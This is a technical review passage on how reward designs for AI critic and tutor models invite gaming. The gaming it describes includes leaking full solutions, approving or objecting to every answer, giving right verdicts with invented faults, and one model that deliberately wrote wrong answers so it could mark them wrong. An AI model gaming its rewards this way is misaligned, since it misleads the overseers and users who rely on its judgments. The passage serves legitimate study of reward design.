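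| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| CTRL | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

CTRL repaired about as many wrong answers as GPT-4o did, but it did better overall because it damaged fewer right ones. That balance is hard to get with correction rewards, which *Critique-RL* (2025) later found could make critics too conservative or too aggressive. With five rounds of critique and revision, CTRL reached 16.24%, about double the starting rate. It also raised GPT-4o, a stronger actor, from 20.61% to 25.45% over five rounds. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, one critique from CTRL helped GPT-4o less than one from the untrained model.

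Reinforcement learning improved revisions much more than it improved the critic's verdicts on whether programs were correct. It raised the share of correct revisions from 8.36% to 11.76%, but added only half a point to the verdict score, which averages F1 for passing and failing programs. The first stage of training had already raised that score from 61.2 to 68.6.

Xie and colleagues had argued from a simulation that good feedback can make up for weak judgment. They assumed that the actor's first answer is right 10% of the time and that, with strong feedback, each revision fixes a wrong answer with probability 0.3 and preserves a right one with probability 0.9. They compared this with drawing independent answers and using a judge to choose among them. Strong feedback with a weak judge beat independent answers with a stronger judge.

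This is because, under strong feedback, the share of right answers, *p*, eventually settles where *p* = 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), which is 75% before any selection. For independent answers, the share stays at 10%. The stronger judge in the simulation accepts 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so a random pick from the independent answers it accepts is right only 28% of the time.

However, the simulation represents feedback only by these two probabilities, so a critic that explained errors could have the same values as one that supplied replacement programs.

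### Why a solution earns as much as a critique

The critique affects the reward, r_refine, only by changing which revision the actor writes. If two critiques lead to the same revisions equally often, they earn the same average reward, even if one explains the error and the other never mentions it.

Suppose a critic can solve 80% of problems and always writes out its own answer. If the actor copies that answer 95% of the time, at least 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of revisions will be correct, even though the critic has located no errors and did not need to read the actor's answer. Suppose another critic finds the error in 90% of wrong answers and explains it well, but the actor repairs only 70% of those, so 0.90 × 0.70 = 63% of wrong answers are corrected. On wrong answers, training would therefore favour the critic that writes solutions.

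This incentive depends on how well the critic can solve the problems, and it is strongest when the critic is much better at solving them than its actor. CTRL's critic started from a model that solved only 7.88% of CodeContests problems, so writing out full solutions would rarely have worked there. The same model solved 77.83% of MBPP+, a benchmark of basic programming tasks, where the strategy would often have worked.

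Later changes to the formula have not removed the problem. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, train the critic and the actor together and give the critic

ln((1 − *s*₀ + η) / (1 − *s*₁ + η)),

where *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the actor's scores before and after the critique, on a scale up to 1, and η is a small constant. This gives more credit for improving an answer that is already good. Ignoring η, going from 0.9 to 0.95 earns 0.69, while going from 0.1 to 0.15 earns 0.06. But for any given first score, a higher second score still earns more, however the actor reached it. In this set-up the actor makes its second attempt from the question and the critique alone, without its first attempt, which gives the critic even more reason to write instructions for solving the task.

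### How much of the fix CTRL's critiques contain

Xie and colleagues told the critic "Do NOT provide direct solutions", but the reward did not enforce this. The three critiques printed in the paper contain no code, but they differ greatly in how much of the solution they give away.

The shortest critique is a good one. The task was to check whether every odd position in a list holds an odd number. The critique explains that the program also requires even numbers at even positions, which was not part of the task. Its suggested fix mostly restates the task.

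Another example concerns numbers arranged in a circle. The program receives a record of which neighbours are equal and must decide whether any set of numbers could fit it. The critique vaguely locates the error where the circle closes. It then describes a different algorithm step by step. The program should use a union-find structure, which keeps track of groups, to join positions that must be equal, then check whether any two positions that must differ are in the same group. A competent programmer could write a correct program from these suggestions without seeing the original.

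The remaining critique mixes a real error with an invented one. The task was to count the stretches of a binary string that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The program counted each kind and added the totals, so it double-counted stretches that met both conditions. The critique mentions this overlap, but it also falsely claims that the program fails to consider every stretch. It recommends checking all of them with nested loops, though subtracting the double count would have been a much smaller fix.

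Advice of that sort may help explain why programs ran out of time more often after revision. On LiveCodeBench, the source of the binary-string problem, 16.6% of programs revised with CTRL's help ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the originals. On CodeContests, revisions made with CTRL also resembled the original programs less, with an average similarity score of 0.31, compared with 0.48 for revisions made with the untrained critic. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that CTRL recommends major changes when a program needs them. A critic that often proposed replacement algorithms would produce the same figures, and three examples are too few to show how often CTRL did this.

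### Measured leakage in AI tutors

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much this reward increases leakage in a critic. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) treated leakage as a known problem and used rules to screen their critic's first training examples for it, but this does not remove the incentive to leak during reinforcement learning.

The best evidence comes from models trained as tutors. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) had a tutor model discuss a mathematics problem with a student model. The student then attempted the same problem several times with the conversation still in view, and the tutor's reward was the share of correct attempts. The researchers subtracted a penalty λ from this reward if any of several AI judgments rejected the conversation for leaking the answer or being unhelpful.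 A model from another family measured leakage on problems outside the training set.

| Tutor | Rise in student's success (percentage points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

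Without a penalty, training tripled the leakage rate. The student's success rose while a separate model's score for teaching quality fell from −0.2 to −2.8, so leakage here shows both signs of a degenerate strategy. Tutors with low penalties leaked even when their prompts told them not to, sometimes by asking questions like "2+3=?" that left only a trivial last step. The instruction in CTRL's prompt is therefore weak protection against leakage.

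The size of the penalty, λ, matters because judges miss some leaks. Suppose a leak raises the student's success rate from 50% to 95%, and the judges accept every conversation that has no leak. Leaking then earns more reward on average whenever the judges' chance of catching it is below 0.45/λ. That threshold is 90% when λ is 0.5 and 30% when λ is 1.5.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to remove the incentive to hand over the solution by changing the test. The student attempts a new variant of the problem and sees only its own side of the conversation, so telling it the answer should not help. A tutor trained this way still handed over the solution in 61% of conversations. Adding a fixed penalty for giving a solution or stating something false reduced this to 31%, while the student's gain stayed nearly the same, at 0.25 compared with 0.23. Macina and colleagues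 conclude that training does not remove a habit that doesn't lower the reward. The comparison used one small model and one training run per version.

Leakage rates are comparable only within a study. The starting model leaked the solution in 29.3% of conversations in the 2025 experiment but in 93% under the 2026 team's set-up, where the tutor trained from it with a penalty still leaked in 83%.

Whether the critic can see the answer also affects how often it leaks the solution. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), an AI judge checked teacher models' replies to a student for such leaks. No more than 5% of replies contained one, and teachers without the reference answer leaked least.

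### When a leaked fix is useful

A leaked fix is a good outcome for someone who only wants a working program. Unit tests can check the new program, and nobody has to understand what was wrong with the old one. There is also good reason to reward revisions, because a critic can give the right verdict without giving useful advice. Tang and colleagues found that a critic trained by imitation judged 80.6% of answers to competition problems correctly, but its critiques raised the actor's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone brought the actor's accuracy to 18.5%, and adding a reward for correct revisions brought it to 21.2%.

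For someone who has to judge the original answer, however, a critique that contains only another solution is a second claim to check, and it may be as hard to check as the first. It still provides some evidence. Suppose the actor is right 60% of the time, the critic's own solutions are right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and they never make the same mistake. They will disagree on 52% of problems, and the actor will be right in only 23% of those cases. But the reader has to know the critic's success rate to draw that conclusion, and that rate is unknown for problems that nobody can check. A second model could provide the same evidence by answering the question without writing a critique.

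### Tests for leakage

A direct test is to delete the answer from the critique and let the actor revise again. In the example of the critic that solves 80% of problems, success would fall from 76% to the actor's own rate without help. Deleting only the final answer may not be enough. *Feedback Friction* (2025), a study of how models use feedback, also hides the partial products in multiplication problems, because an actor that sees them only has to add them up.

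Automatic filters for leaked answers are crude. *EMO* (2026), a method that rewrites a model's instructions while it is in use, rejects rewrites with phrases such as "the answer is X", and an early version of its filter wrongly flagged a formatting instruction as a leak. No such filter would catch the union-find recipe, which contains no final answer. Deletion can also remove legitimate evidence, such as the correct output that proves a program wrong, so a fair test would compare deleting suspected leaks with deleting a similar amount of other text.

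Another approach is to use a weak actor that can copy code but seldom repairs it. If it succeeds almost as often as a strong actor, the critique probably contains the solution. CTRL's success with GPT-4o does not show whether its critiques contain solutions, because a strong actor can also make use of an explanation. Researchers could also hide the original answer from the actor, which would make an explanation of an error hard to use but leave a complete solution just as useful.

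Neither method checks whether the critic found the error, so it helps to score that directly, using planted errors or solutions in which people have marked the faulty step. Tang and colleagues did this with ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions marked this way, and their critic did better than critics trained on step-by-step labels. The result is encouraging, but they also rewarded the critic for correct verdicts, so it can't be attributed to the revision reward alone.

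Scoring a critique only on whether it locates the error can still reward it for handing over the solution. A critique that only rewrites the last line of the `/safedir` function points to the right place without explaining anything. Asking the critic for an input that makes the program fail would test whether it can show what the error does.

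## Critics that defend or attack every answer, 2025 to 2026

Rewarding a critic for the corrected answer also affects how readily it objects. An objection may lead the actor to fix a wrong answer, or to replace a right one with a wrong one. A critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones can still raise its average reward by approving every answer or objecting to every answer. *Critique-RL*, which Zhiheng Xi and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance released in October 2025, describes critics that drifted toward each of these extremes, depending on the reward.

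### Three rewards for a corrected answer

The team used GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems, and Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters. They trained an actor to solve problems and to follow critiques faithfully when revising, then kept it fixed. They first trained the critic to imitate critiques that had led to correct revisions, then trained it by reinforcement learning with each of three rewards, which score the possible outcomes of a revision differently.

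| Original answer | Revised answer | r_refine | r_Δ | r_correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

r_refine is the reward that CTRL used. r_Δ is the change in correctness between the two answers. r_correction concentrates on fixing errors and gives only a little for leaving a right answer intact.

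With r_refine and r_Δ, the critic led the actor to change fewer right answers to wrong ones as training went on, but it hardly improved at getting wrong answers fixed. The team calls this critic conservative because it encouraged the actor to keep its answers. With r_correction, the critic got the actor to fix more wrong answers but still led it to change right ones to wrong ones. The team calls this critic aggressive. Accuracy after revision was unsatisfactory in both cases.

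The critic's verdicts help explain this. Under each reward, they became more accurate for either right or wrong answers and less accurate for the other. A critic can show this pattern without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. If it becomes more lenient, it approves more of both, and if it becomes stricter, it rejects more of both. The team tentatively suggests that the rewards don't develop this ability because they depend only on the actor's answers.

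These patterns come from training curves for one small model on one easy set of problems, but the same paper has a sign of conservatism in another test. The team paired several 7-billion-parameter critics with a much larger actor on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions outside the training data. The actor answered 21.4% of them correctly, so a critic that approved everything would also have been right 21.4% of the time. The critic trained by CTRL's method judged 21.1% of the answers correctly, and one trained by Retroformer's judged 21.4% correctly, so both had probably approved nearly every answer. A critic trained only by imitation scored 23.0%, so the habit did not begin with reinforcement learning, but rewarding corrections did not reduce it.

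### Why r_refine and r_Δ teach the same thing

r_Δ looks stricter than r_refine because it gives −1 when a right answer goes wrong. In fact, the two rewards push the critic in the same direction on average. A policy gradient, the quantity that tells training how to adjust the critic, has the form

∇J = E[*r* · ∇log π(*c* | *x*, *y*)],

where π(*c* | *x*, *y*) is the probability that the critic writes critique *c* for question *x* and answer *y*. Now r_Δ equals r_refine minus *b*, where *b* is 1 if the original answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The actor wrote that answer before the critic read it, so no critique can change *b*. Its contribution to the gradient is

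−*b* · Σ π(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∇log π(*c* | *x*, *y*) = −*b* · ∇Σ π(*c* | *x*, *y*) = −*b* · ∇1 = 0,

with the sums running over all possible critiques. The probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

For example, suppose a critic trained with GRPO writes eight critiques of a correct answer, and two of them lead the actor to replace it with a wrong one. Under r_refine, the six harmless critiques each earn 1 and the two harmful ones earn 0. Under r_Δ, they earn 0 and −1. In both cases, the harmless critiques score 0.25 above the group's average and the harmful ones 0.75 below it. Subtracting the original answer's score can change how noisy some algorithms' updates are, but it doesn't change the critic's incentives.

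r_correction does change the incentive. It multiplies r_refine by 0.2 whenever the original answer was right, so breaking a right answer costs only a fifth as much as fixing a wrong one earns.

### When silence pays and when attack pays

Consider an example with hypothetical numbers. Suppose that 70% of the actor's answers are right, close to the 66% that Qwen2.5-3B achieved on GSM8K, and that the critic cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. If the critic objects, the actor changes 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and fixes 40% of its wrong answers. If the critic approves, the actor keeps its answer.

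Under r_refine, objecting to every answer loses 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 per answer and gains 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so silence is the better policy. Under r_correction, the loss shrinks to 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.042 while the gain is still 0.12, so objecting to every answer earns more than silence.

A critic with perfect judgment would earn even more under either reward, because it would object only to wrong answers and collect the 0.12 without any loss. But once a critic has learned to attack everything under r_correction, perfect judgment would earn it only another 0.042. The training signal is also noisy, since in this example 60% of justified objections earn nothing because the actor fails to fix the error. Learning to object more or less often is much simpler than learning to find errors in arithmetic. That probably explains why the critics learned it first, although the team did not test this explanation.

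The same reasoning applies to a critic with some ability to judge. Let *q* be the probability, given everything the critic can tell, that the answer is wrong. Let *f* be the chance that an objection fixes a wrong answer and *b* the chance that it breaks a right one. If a fix is worth *G* and a break costs *L*, objecting pays when

*q* · *f* · *G* > (1 − *q*) · *b* · *L*.

With the rates above, the critic should object under r_refine when *q* is more than 43%, and under r_correction when it is more than 13%. A correction reward therefore sets how likely an error must be before the critic should object. This threshold also depends on the actor. Objections are riskier when the actor readily gives up right answers, so a critic trained with such an actor may object too rarely when paired with one that changes its answers less readily.

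### Training judgment before helpfulness

To fix this, the team rewarded judgment directly before rewarding corrections. In stage one, the critic labels each step of the solution and then the final answer as right or wrong. Its reward, r_dis, is 1 if the final verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. A KL penalty keeps the critic close to the version trained by imitation. The reward doesn't depend on whether the actor could use the critique to improve its solution.

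In stage two, the critic trains to maximize the average of

r_refine + β₁ · r_dis − β₂ · KL,

where KL now measures the distance from the stage-one critic. The verdict term keeps paying for good judgment while the critic learns to write more useful advice, and the KL term discourages it from forgetting what it learned in stage one.

In the illustration, perfect judgment earns 0.12 more than silence under r_refine. The verdict term adds 0.3 × β₁ to this advantage, because a silent critic already gives the right verdict on 70% of answers. The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in its account of the training and 0.9 in a sensitivity analysis. The total advantage would be 0.18 with the first value and 0.39 with the second, so the discrepancy matters for anyone repeating the work. The sensitivity analysis covers only 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92, which is too narrow a range to resolve the discrepancy.

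The team tested the parts of the method with Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. The figures below are percentages.

| Version | MATH: right after revision | MATH: right verdicts | AQuA: right after revision | AQuA: right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.2 | 66.5 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| Both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
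| No stage one | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| No stage two | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Stage two without its verdict and KL terms | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
| Stage two with r_Δ | 48.2 | 82.6 | 53.9 | 68.4 |
| Stage two with r_correction | 47.7 | 82.0 | 54.7 | 68.4 |

The r_Δ run is in effect an accidental repeat of the main experiment, because r_Δ and r_refine have the same expected gradient. The two runs differ by 0.4 points on MATH but by 2.8 points on AQuA, whose test set has only 254 questions. Most of the other differences in AQuA accuracy are about that size and could be due to chance.

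The MATH results are more informative. Stage one alone improved verdicts by 12 points but the revised answers by less than 2. Stage two supplied most of the improvement in revisions. When the team removed the verdict and KL terms from stage two, the share of correct verdicts on AQuA fell back to its level before reinforcement learning. With those terms, even the aggressive r_correction lowered MATH performance by only 0.9 points. Preserving the critic's judgment seems to matter more than the choice of correction reward. However, removing a stage also removes up to 500 training steps, and the table doesn't separate the two effects.

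With the 7-billion-parameter model, Critique-RL's two-stage method improved accuracy over the actor working without a critic by an average of 9.02 percentage points on three sets of problems like those used in training and 5.70 points on two others. CTRL's method improved it by 5.13 and 3.25 points. On the first three sets, Critique-RL's verdicts were also right 6 to 14 points more often than CTRL's.

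The critic's judgment did not transfer well to harder material. On the TheoremQA test with the large actor, Critique-RL's verdicts were right 46.6% of the time, about double the rate for the other critics. But most of the actor's answers were wrong, and a critic that rejected every one would have been right 78.6% of the time. In a similar test with an actor trained for long reasoning, the other critics again seem to have approved almost everything, yet the actor's accuracy rose by 7 to 8 points with them, compared with 8.8 points with Critique-RL. Much of the gain in that test may have come from giving the actor a second attempt.

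The team also checked whether the advice itself had improved. When an outside checker told the actor which answers were wrong, so that the critic's verdict no longer mattered, Critique-RL still beat the other critics. GPT-4o rated 93.3% of 600 critiques as high quality, but the team had drawn all 600 from cases where a wrong answer became right, which excluded every critique that failed to help or made a right answer wrong.

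Another experiment used news summaries, which have no single correct answer. Scores of the revised summaries improved by 1.12 points, but the same reward model scored summaries in both training and the final evaluation, so the improvement could come from over-optimization.

### Other ways to price an objection

RefCritic, which Tang and colleagues released three months before Critique-RL, already rewarded both verdicts and corrections. Its critic earns 1 for a correct verdict. If it rejects a wrong answer, it also earns λ times the share of eight revisions that are right.

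In May 2026, three more teams proposed rewards for giving or responding to criticism. *ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to help another model detect sarcasm in posts that combine an image with text. The critic earns 1 when its feedback fixes a wrong answer, −1 when it breaks a right one and 0 when it makes no difference. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the model that receives the criticism. That model earns 1.0 for correcting its answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one, and loses 1.0 for abandoning a right answer and 0.1 for staying wrong. *CRITIC-R1* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic for systems that search documents before answering. Its conservative reward punishes false alarms more heavily than missed errors.

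The table applies the illustrative rates of 40% for fixes and 30% for breaks to each reward. It uses ReCrit's weights as if they were a critic's.

| Reward | Probability of an error above which objecting pays |
|---|---|
| r_correction | 13% |
| RefCritic, with λ = 1 | 42% |
| r_refine, r_Δ and ProCrit's correction term | 43% |
| Critique-RL, stage two | 45% or 48%, depending on β₁ |
| ReCrit | 52% |
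| CRITIC-R1, verdict reward | 68% |

If 30% of answers are wrong, a critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones gets the highest expected reward by approving everything, under all of these rewards except r_correction. So the newer weights do not remove the incentive to approve everything. They can help only if they make good judgment easier to learn, or if the developer changes the mixture of right and wrong answers.

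### Balancing right and wrong answers

Tang and colleagues balanced the data by keeping at most one right and one wrong answer to each problem. With half the answers wrong, a critic that approves every answer earns an average of only 0.5 per answer from the verdict reward. A critic that objects to every answer earns the same 0.5, plus some reward for the errors the actor fixes. Balancing the data therefore replaces the incentive to approve everything with a weaker incentive to object to everything.

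RefCritic does not seem to have learned to attack or approve every answer. Its score on ProcessBench, a benchmark of marked mathematical solutions, is the harmonic mean of its performance on right and on wrong solutions, so a critic that did either would score zero. The version of RefCritic built on a Qwen model scored 68.0, compared with 49.7 for the same model without RefCritic's training. This evidence is indirect, because the main results do not include how often its objections turned right answers into wrong ones.

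Tang and colleagues also ran the control that Critique-RL's ablation lacks, and found that the double reward works but that the correction reward contributes modestly. They first trained the critic on verdicts alone for 600 steps, then continued for 300 steps either with or without the correction reward. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the actor's accuracy rose from 18.5% to 21.2%, with 1.1 points coming from longer training and 1.6 from the correction reward. The correction reward added 1.3 and 2.1 points on two other sets of problems. For a stronger model trained to reason at length, switching to the correction reward added 1.2 points on the AIME problems but slightly lowered accuracy on the other two sets.

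Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, measured the effect of balance more directly. They trained one model both to answer mathematics problems and to judge its own answers. With one right and one wrong answer per question, 78.6% of its verdicts were correct, compared with 74.9% when the team sampled answers at random. They could also shift the model's threshold for approving an answer by changing the rewards. A reward of 0.8 for catching a wrong answer and 0.6 for recognizing a right one made the model's approvals more reliable, but it approved fewer of the right answers. Reversing the rewards had the opposite effect.

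The same study contains an extreme case of attacking every answer. In one version, the model wrote new answers throughout training, but only its critiques earned reward. It appeared to learn to write wrong answers on purpose and mark them all wrong, which is easy and requires no judgment. Giving it a fixed set of answers to critique avoided the problem. This is a good reason to keep the actor separate from the critic, or at least to reward the model for its answers too.

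### Paying nothing for feedback without effect

ProCrit's correction term gives zero for feedback that makes no difference, which its developers say prevents the critic from learning generic or unnecessary comments. But each answer in their task is either right or wrong, and for such answers the term is identical to r_Δ. By the argument above, it gives the critic the same average incentive as r_refine. When the actor keeps a right answer, the term gives zero to both a generic comment and the best possible one.

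The experiments don't support the claim either. Removing the term lowered F1 after revision from 83.1 to 82.6 on one set of posts and from 80.7 to 79.4 on another. Removing the reward for correct formatting, which has nothing to do with the content of the feedback, lowered F1 by 0.7 and 0.6 points. The team did not measure how generic the feedback was.

Training made the critic more useful overall. On the first set of posts, its feedback raised F1 from 81.1 for the original answers to 83.1, compared with 81.5 for feedback from the critic before reinforcement learning. On Reddit posts, which differ from the Twitter posts used in training, revising answers with the critic's feedback lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 85.7%. Revision increased the number of sarcastic posts correctly identified, but also the number of sincere posts labelled as sarcastic.

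Checking the critique directly is a better way to discourage generic feedback. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a method that selects critiques for training a stronger model. It keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness. The method includes the second check because a correct revision may follow a vague critique that had nothing to do with the improvement. How well the second check works depends on the quality of whatever applies it.

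### Teaching the actor to resist

A critic that attacks everything does less harm if the actor can recognize a bad objection. ReCrit trains a model to do this on multiple-choice science questions. The model answers a question, receives a stock message that challenges, questions or supports its answer, and then answers again. The messages contain no scientific information, so the model has to rely on its own reasoning to decide whether to change its answer. ReCrit aims to lower *b*, the chance that an objection turns a right answer into a wrong one.

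If the four outcomes had equal weights, the reward would depend only on the final answer, with 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under ReCrit's actual weights, abandoning a right answer earns 1.6 points less than keeping it, while correcting a wrong answer earns 1.1 points more than leaving it wrong.

The team added the parts of the method one at a time to a 9-billion-parameter model. The figures are shares of all questions.

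| Version | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.78% | 2.68% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.89% | 3.72% |
| Four-case reward with all training weights | 8.11% | 1.68% |
| With a separate model choosing the final answer | 13.54% | 4.58% |

The final-answer reward made the model change its answers more often, and the changes helped and hurt almost equally. With the four-case reward, corrections of wrong answers nearly tripled and damage to right answers fell, so the evidence supports that reward. The paper's main results, however, come from the complete system, which adds another model that reads the candidate answers and picks one. In that system, damage was higher than before any training, but accuracy still rose from 45.4% to 55.6% because corrections increased much more than damage did.

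The rewards also create a loophole like the one in Yang and colleagues' experiment. A correction earns 1.0 and being right both times earns 0.6, so a model that knows the answer could earn more by getting it wrong at first. ReCrit applies most of the training to the second answer, which should limit this, and first-answer accuracy shows no consistent decline. After training, the 9-billion-parameter model's first-answer accuracy was higher on two of the three test sets and unchanged on the third. A smaller model's fell by 3 points on one test set and by less than 1 point on the others.

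### Making false alarms expensive

CRITIC-R1 was a response to a critic that objected too readily. Before training, its advice lowered the accuracy of the search system from 48.6% to 46.8% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The critic could call an answer correct, incorrect or unsure. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, it earned these rewards for its verdicts:

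| Critic's verdict | Answer is in fact correct | Answer is in fact incorrect | True status is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Incorrect | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Unsure | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The most common of several judgments sampled from a teacher model served as the true status. A second stage added rewards for locating the error, explaining it and proposing a fix, but only when the verdict was right.

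Xiao and colleagues intended the small penalties in the last row to let the critic abstain when in doubt, but the rewards discourage abstaining. Even when the true status is unsure, the verdict "correct" earns more than "unsure". If an answer is either right or wrong, and *q* is the probability that it is wrong, approving it earns 0.7 − *q* on average and rejecting it earns 1.5*q* − 1. At least one of these is always above −0.1, so a critic that maximizes its reward never has a reason to answer "unsure". After training, the critic used both "unsure" and "incorrect" less often.

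Across five sets of questions, the average share of right answers that the critic wrongly rejected fell from 12.9% to 4.6%. The share of wrong answers it caught also fell, from 33.1% to 17.7%. Missing more than four-fifths of errors would be a serious failing for a person who relies on the critic to find them, but Xiao and colleagues argue that missed errors do less harm than false alarms when the system revises its answers. The accuracy results support this, with an average gain of 3.0 points over the system without a critic. On HotpotQA, however, accuracy after the first stage alone was 48.8%, almost the same as with no critic. The second stage raised it to 50.6%.

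Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to tell better judgment from mere reluctance to object. Its measure of discriminability is

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of right answers rejected),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Under the theory's usual assumptions, a critic that only raises its threshold keeps the same *d′*. From the average rates above, CRITIC-R1's *d′* was 0.69 before training and 0.76 afterwards, so most of the drop in false alarms came from objecting less. On HotpotQA, the source of its training questions, *d′* rose from 0.43 to 0.68, a real improvement in judgment. On Natural Questions, a set of queries that people had typed into Google, it fell from 0.74 to 0.63.

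## Critics scored on their verdict, 2025: invented reasons, hedged scores and flagging everything

A developer who knows whether an answer is right can score a critic without running an actor or asking a rater. The critic gives a verdict, and the reward depends on how well the verdict matches the known label. Critique-RL used this reward in its first stage to develop the critic's judgment. The reward also removes the incentive to leak solutions, because no revision follows. But it doesn't depend on anything the critic writes before the verdict, and a critic can sometimes score well without examining the answer.

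### How DeepSeek trained a critic of proofs

Proofs suit this reward because many have no final answer to check against a known solution, and faulty reasoning can still reach a true conclusion. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs and to criticize them. They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and refine them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap got 0.

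The critic reads a problem and a proof, summarizes any faults and predicts the score. If the expert's score is *s* and the critic's is *s′*, the reward is

R_score = 1 − |*s′* − *s*|.

The critic earned 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a miss by one level, and 0 for confusing a perfect proof with a worthless one. The team multiplied this reward by a format term, which was zero if the critique lacked the required phrases, and trained the critic with GRPO.

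Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the expert gives it 0. A critic could point out the division and predict 0, or wrongly claim that the induction has no base case and also predict 0. Both critiques earn the full reward, so training makes both more probable. Shao and colleagues call this a "critical vulnerability" of the reward. They do not report how often their critic invented faults, so the paper shows that the reward allows this, but not that training made it more common.

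*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often critics give bad reasons for a right verdict. It collected 888 AI-written proofs in university-level mathematics, with experts' notes on the errors in each. Eleven models critiqued the proofs, and another model compared each critique with the experts' notes. The share of invalid proofs that the critics correctly rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when their reasons also had to be right. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the share fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with wrong or incomplete reasons.

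Critics can reach the right verdict with flawed reasons even when they see a reference solution. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) showed a small model the correct solution while it criticized an answer, and kept only the critiques with the right verdict. People checked 30 critiques from each of two sets and found 80.0% and 76.7% accurate, so 13 of the 60 had the right verdict but flawed content. Neither study measures how often a critic's reasons are wrong before and after training on verdicts, so these figures show how common flawed reasons are among critiques with the right verdict, but not how much training increases that rate.

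### Meta-verification

Shao and colleagues responded with meta-verification, which checks whether the faults named in a critique exist and justify its score. They first trained a critic with the reward above, then asked mathematicians to rate its critiques. A critique got 0 if all the faults it named were unfounded. It got 0.5 if only some were, if its wording was inaccurate, or if its score did not fit the faults it had named. Otherwise it got 1. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. The meta-verifier's reward also depended only on how close its rating was to the mathematician's, so nothing checked the reasons it gave.

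The critic's new reward was

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. The reason for multiplying lies in the rating instructions. A critique that finds no fault counts as reasonable even when the proof contains obvious errors, so R_meta measures something like precision and ignores recall. On its own, it would give full marks to a critic that approved everything. R_score supplies the missing check, because approving a flawed proof gives the wrong score. The table works through the possibilities for a proof that the expert scored 0.

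| Critique | R_score | R_meta | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the fatal error, predicts 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the fatal error and an invented one, predicts 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names only an invented error, predicts 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds no fault, predicts 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the team had added the two terms, the last two critiques would each have earned half the maximum.

The product still leaves an incentive to say little. Once a critique has named a fatal error, reporting a second real error adds nothing to the reward, while reporting an unfounded one halves it. The safest critique therefore names only one error that is certain to be real. That is enough to decide whether to accept the proof, but repairing it requires knowing the other errors too.

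Multiplying also weakens the training signal. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train critics to judge whether an image matches its description. They note that the product gives no credit for locating a fault unless the verdict is right. If the verdict is right with probability *p*, the average signal about explanations is multiplied by *p*. They tried separating the two rewards, training verdicts on all the images and location on a copy of the flawed ones. On a test of image verdicts, separate training scored 66.8% against 66.1% for the product with one model, and 68.0% against 67.1% with another. They describe the advantage as substantial, but it is less than one percentage point with either model.

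They also replaced the checking model with a rule. The critic draws a box around the fault, and its reward is the area the box shares with a reference box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A box around the whole image therefore earns little, and there is no checking model to fool. Critics trained this way scored within 0.1 points of critics trained with a model checking their written explanations. But the rule needs a reference box for every fault, so it would not work for a gap in a proof, which has no location a box could mark.

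### The rise from 0.85 to 0.96

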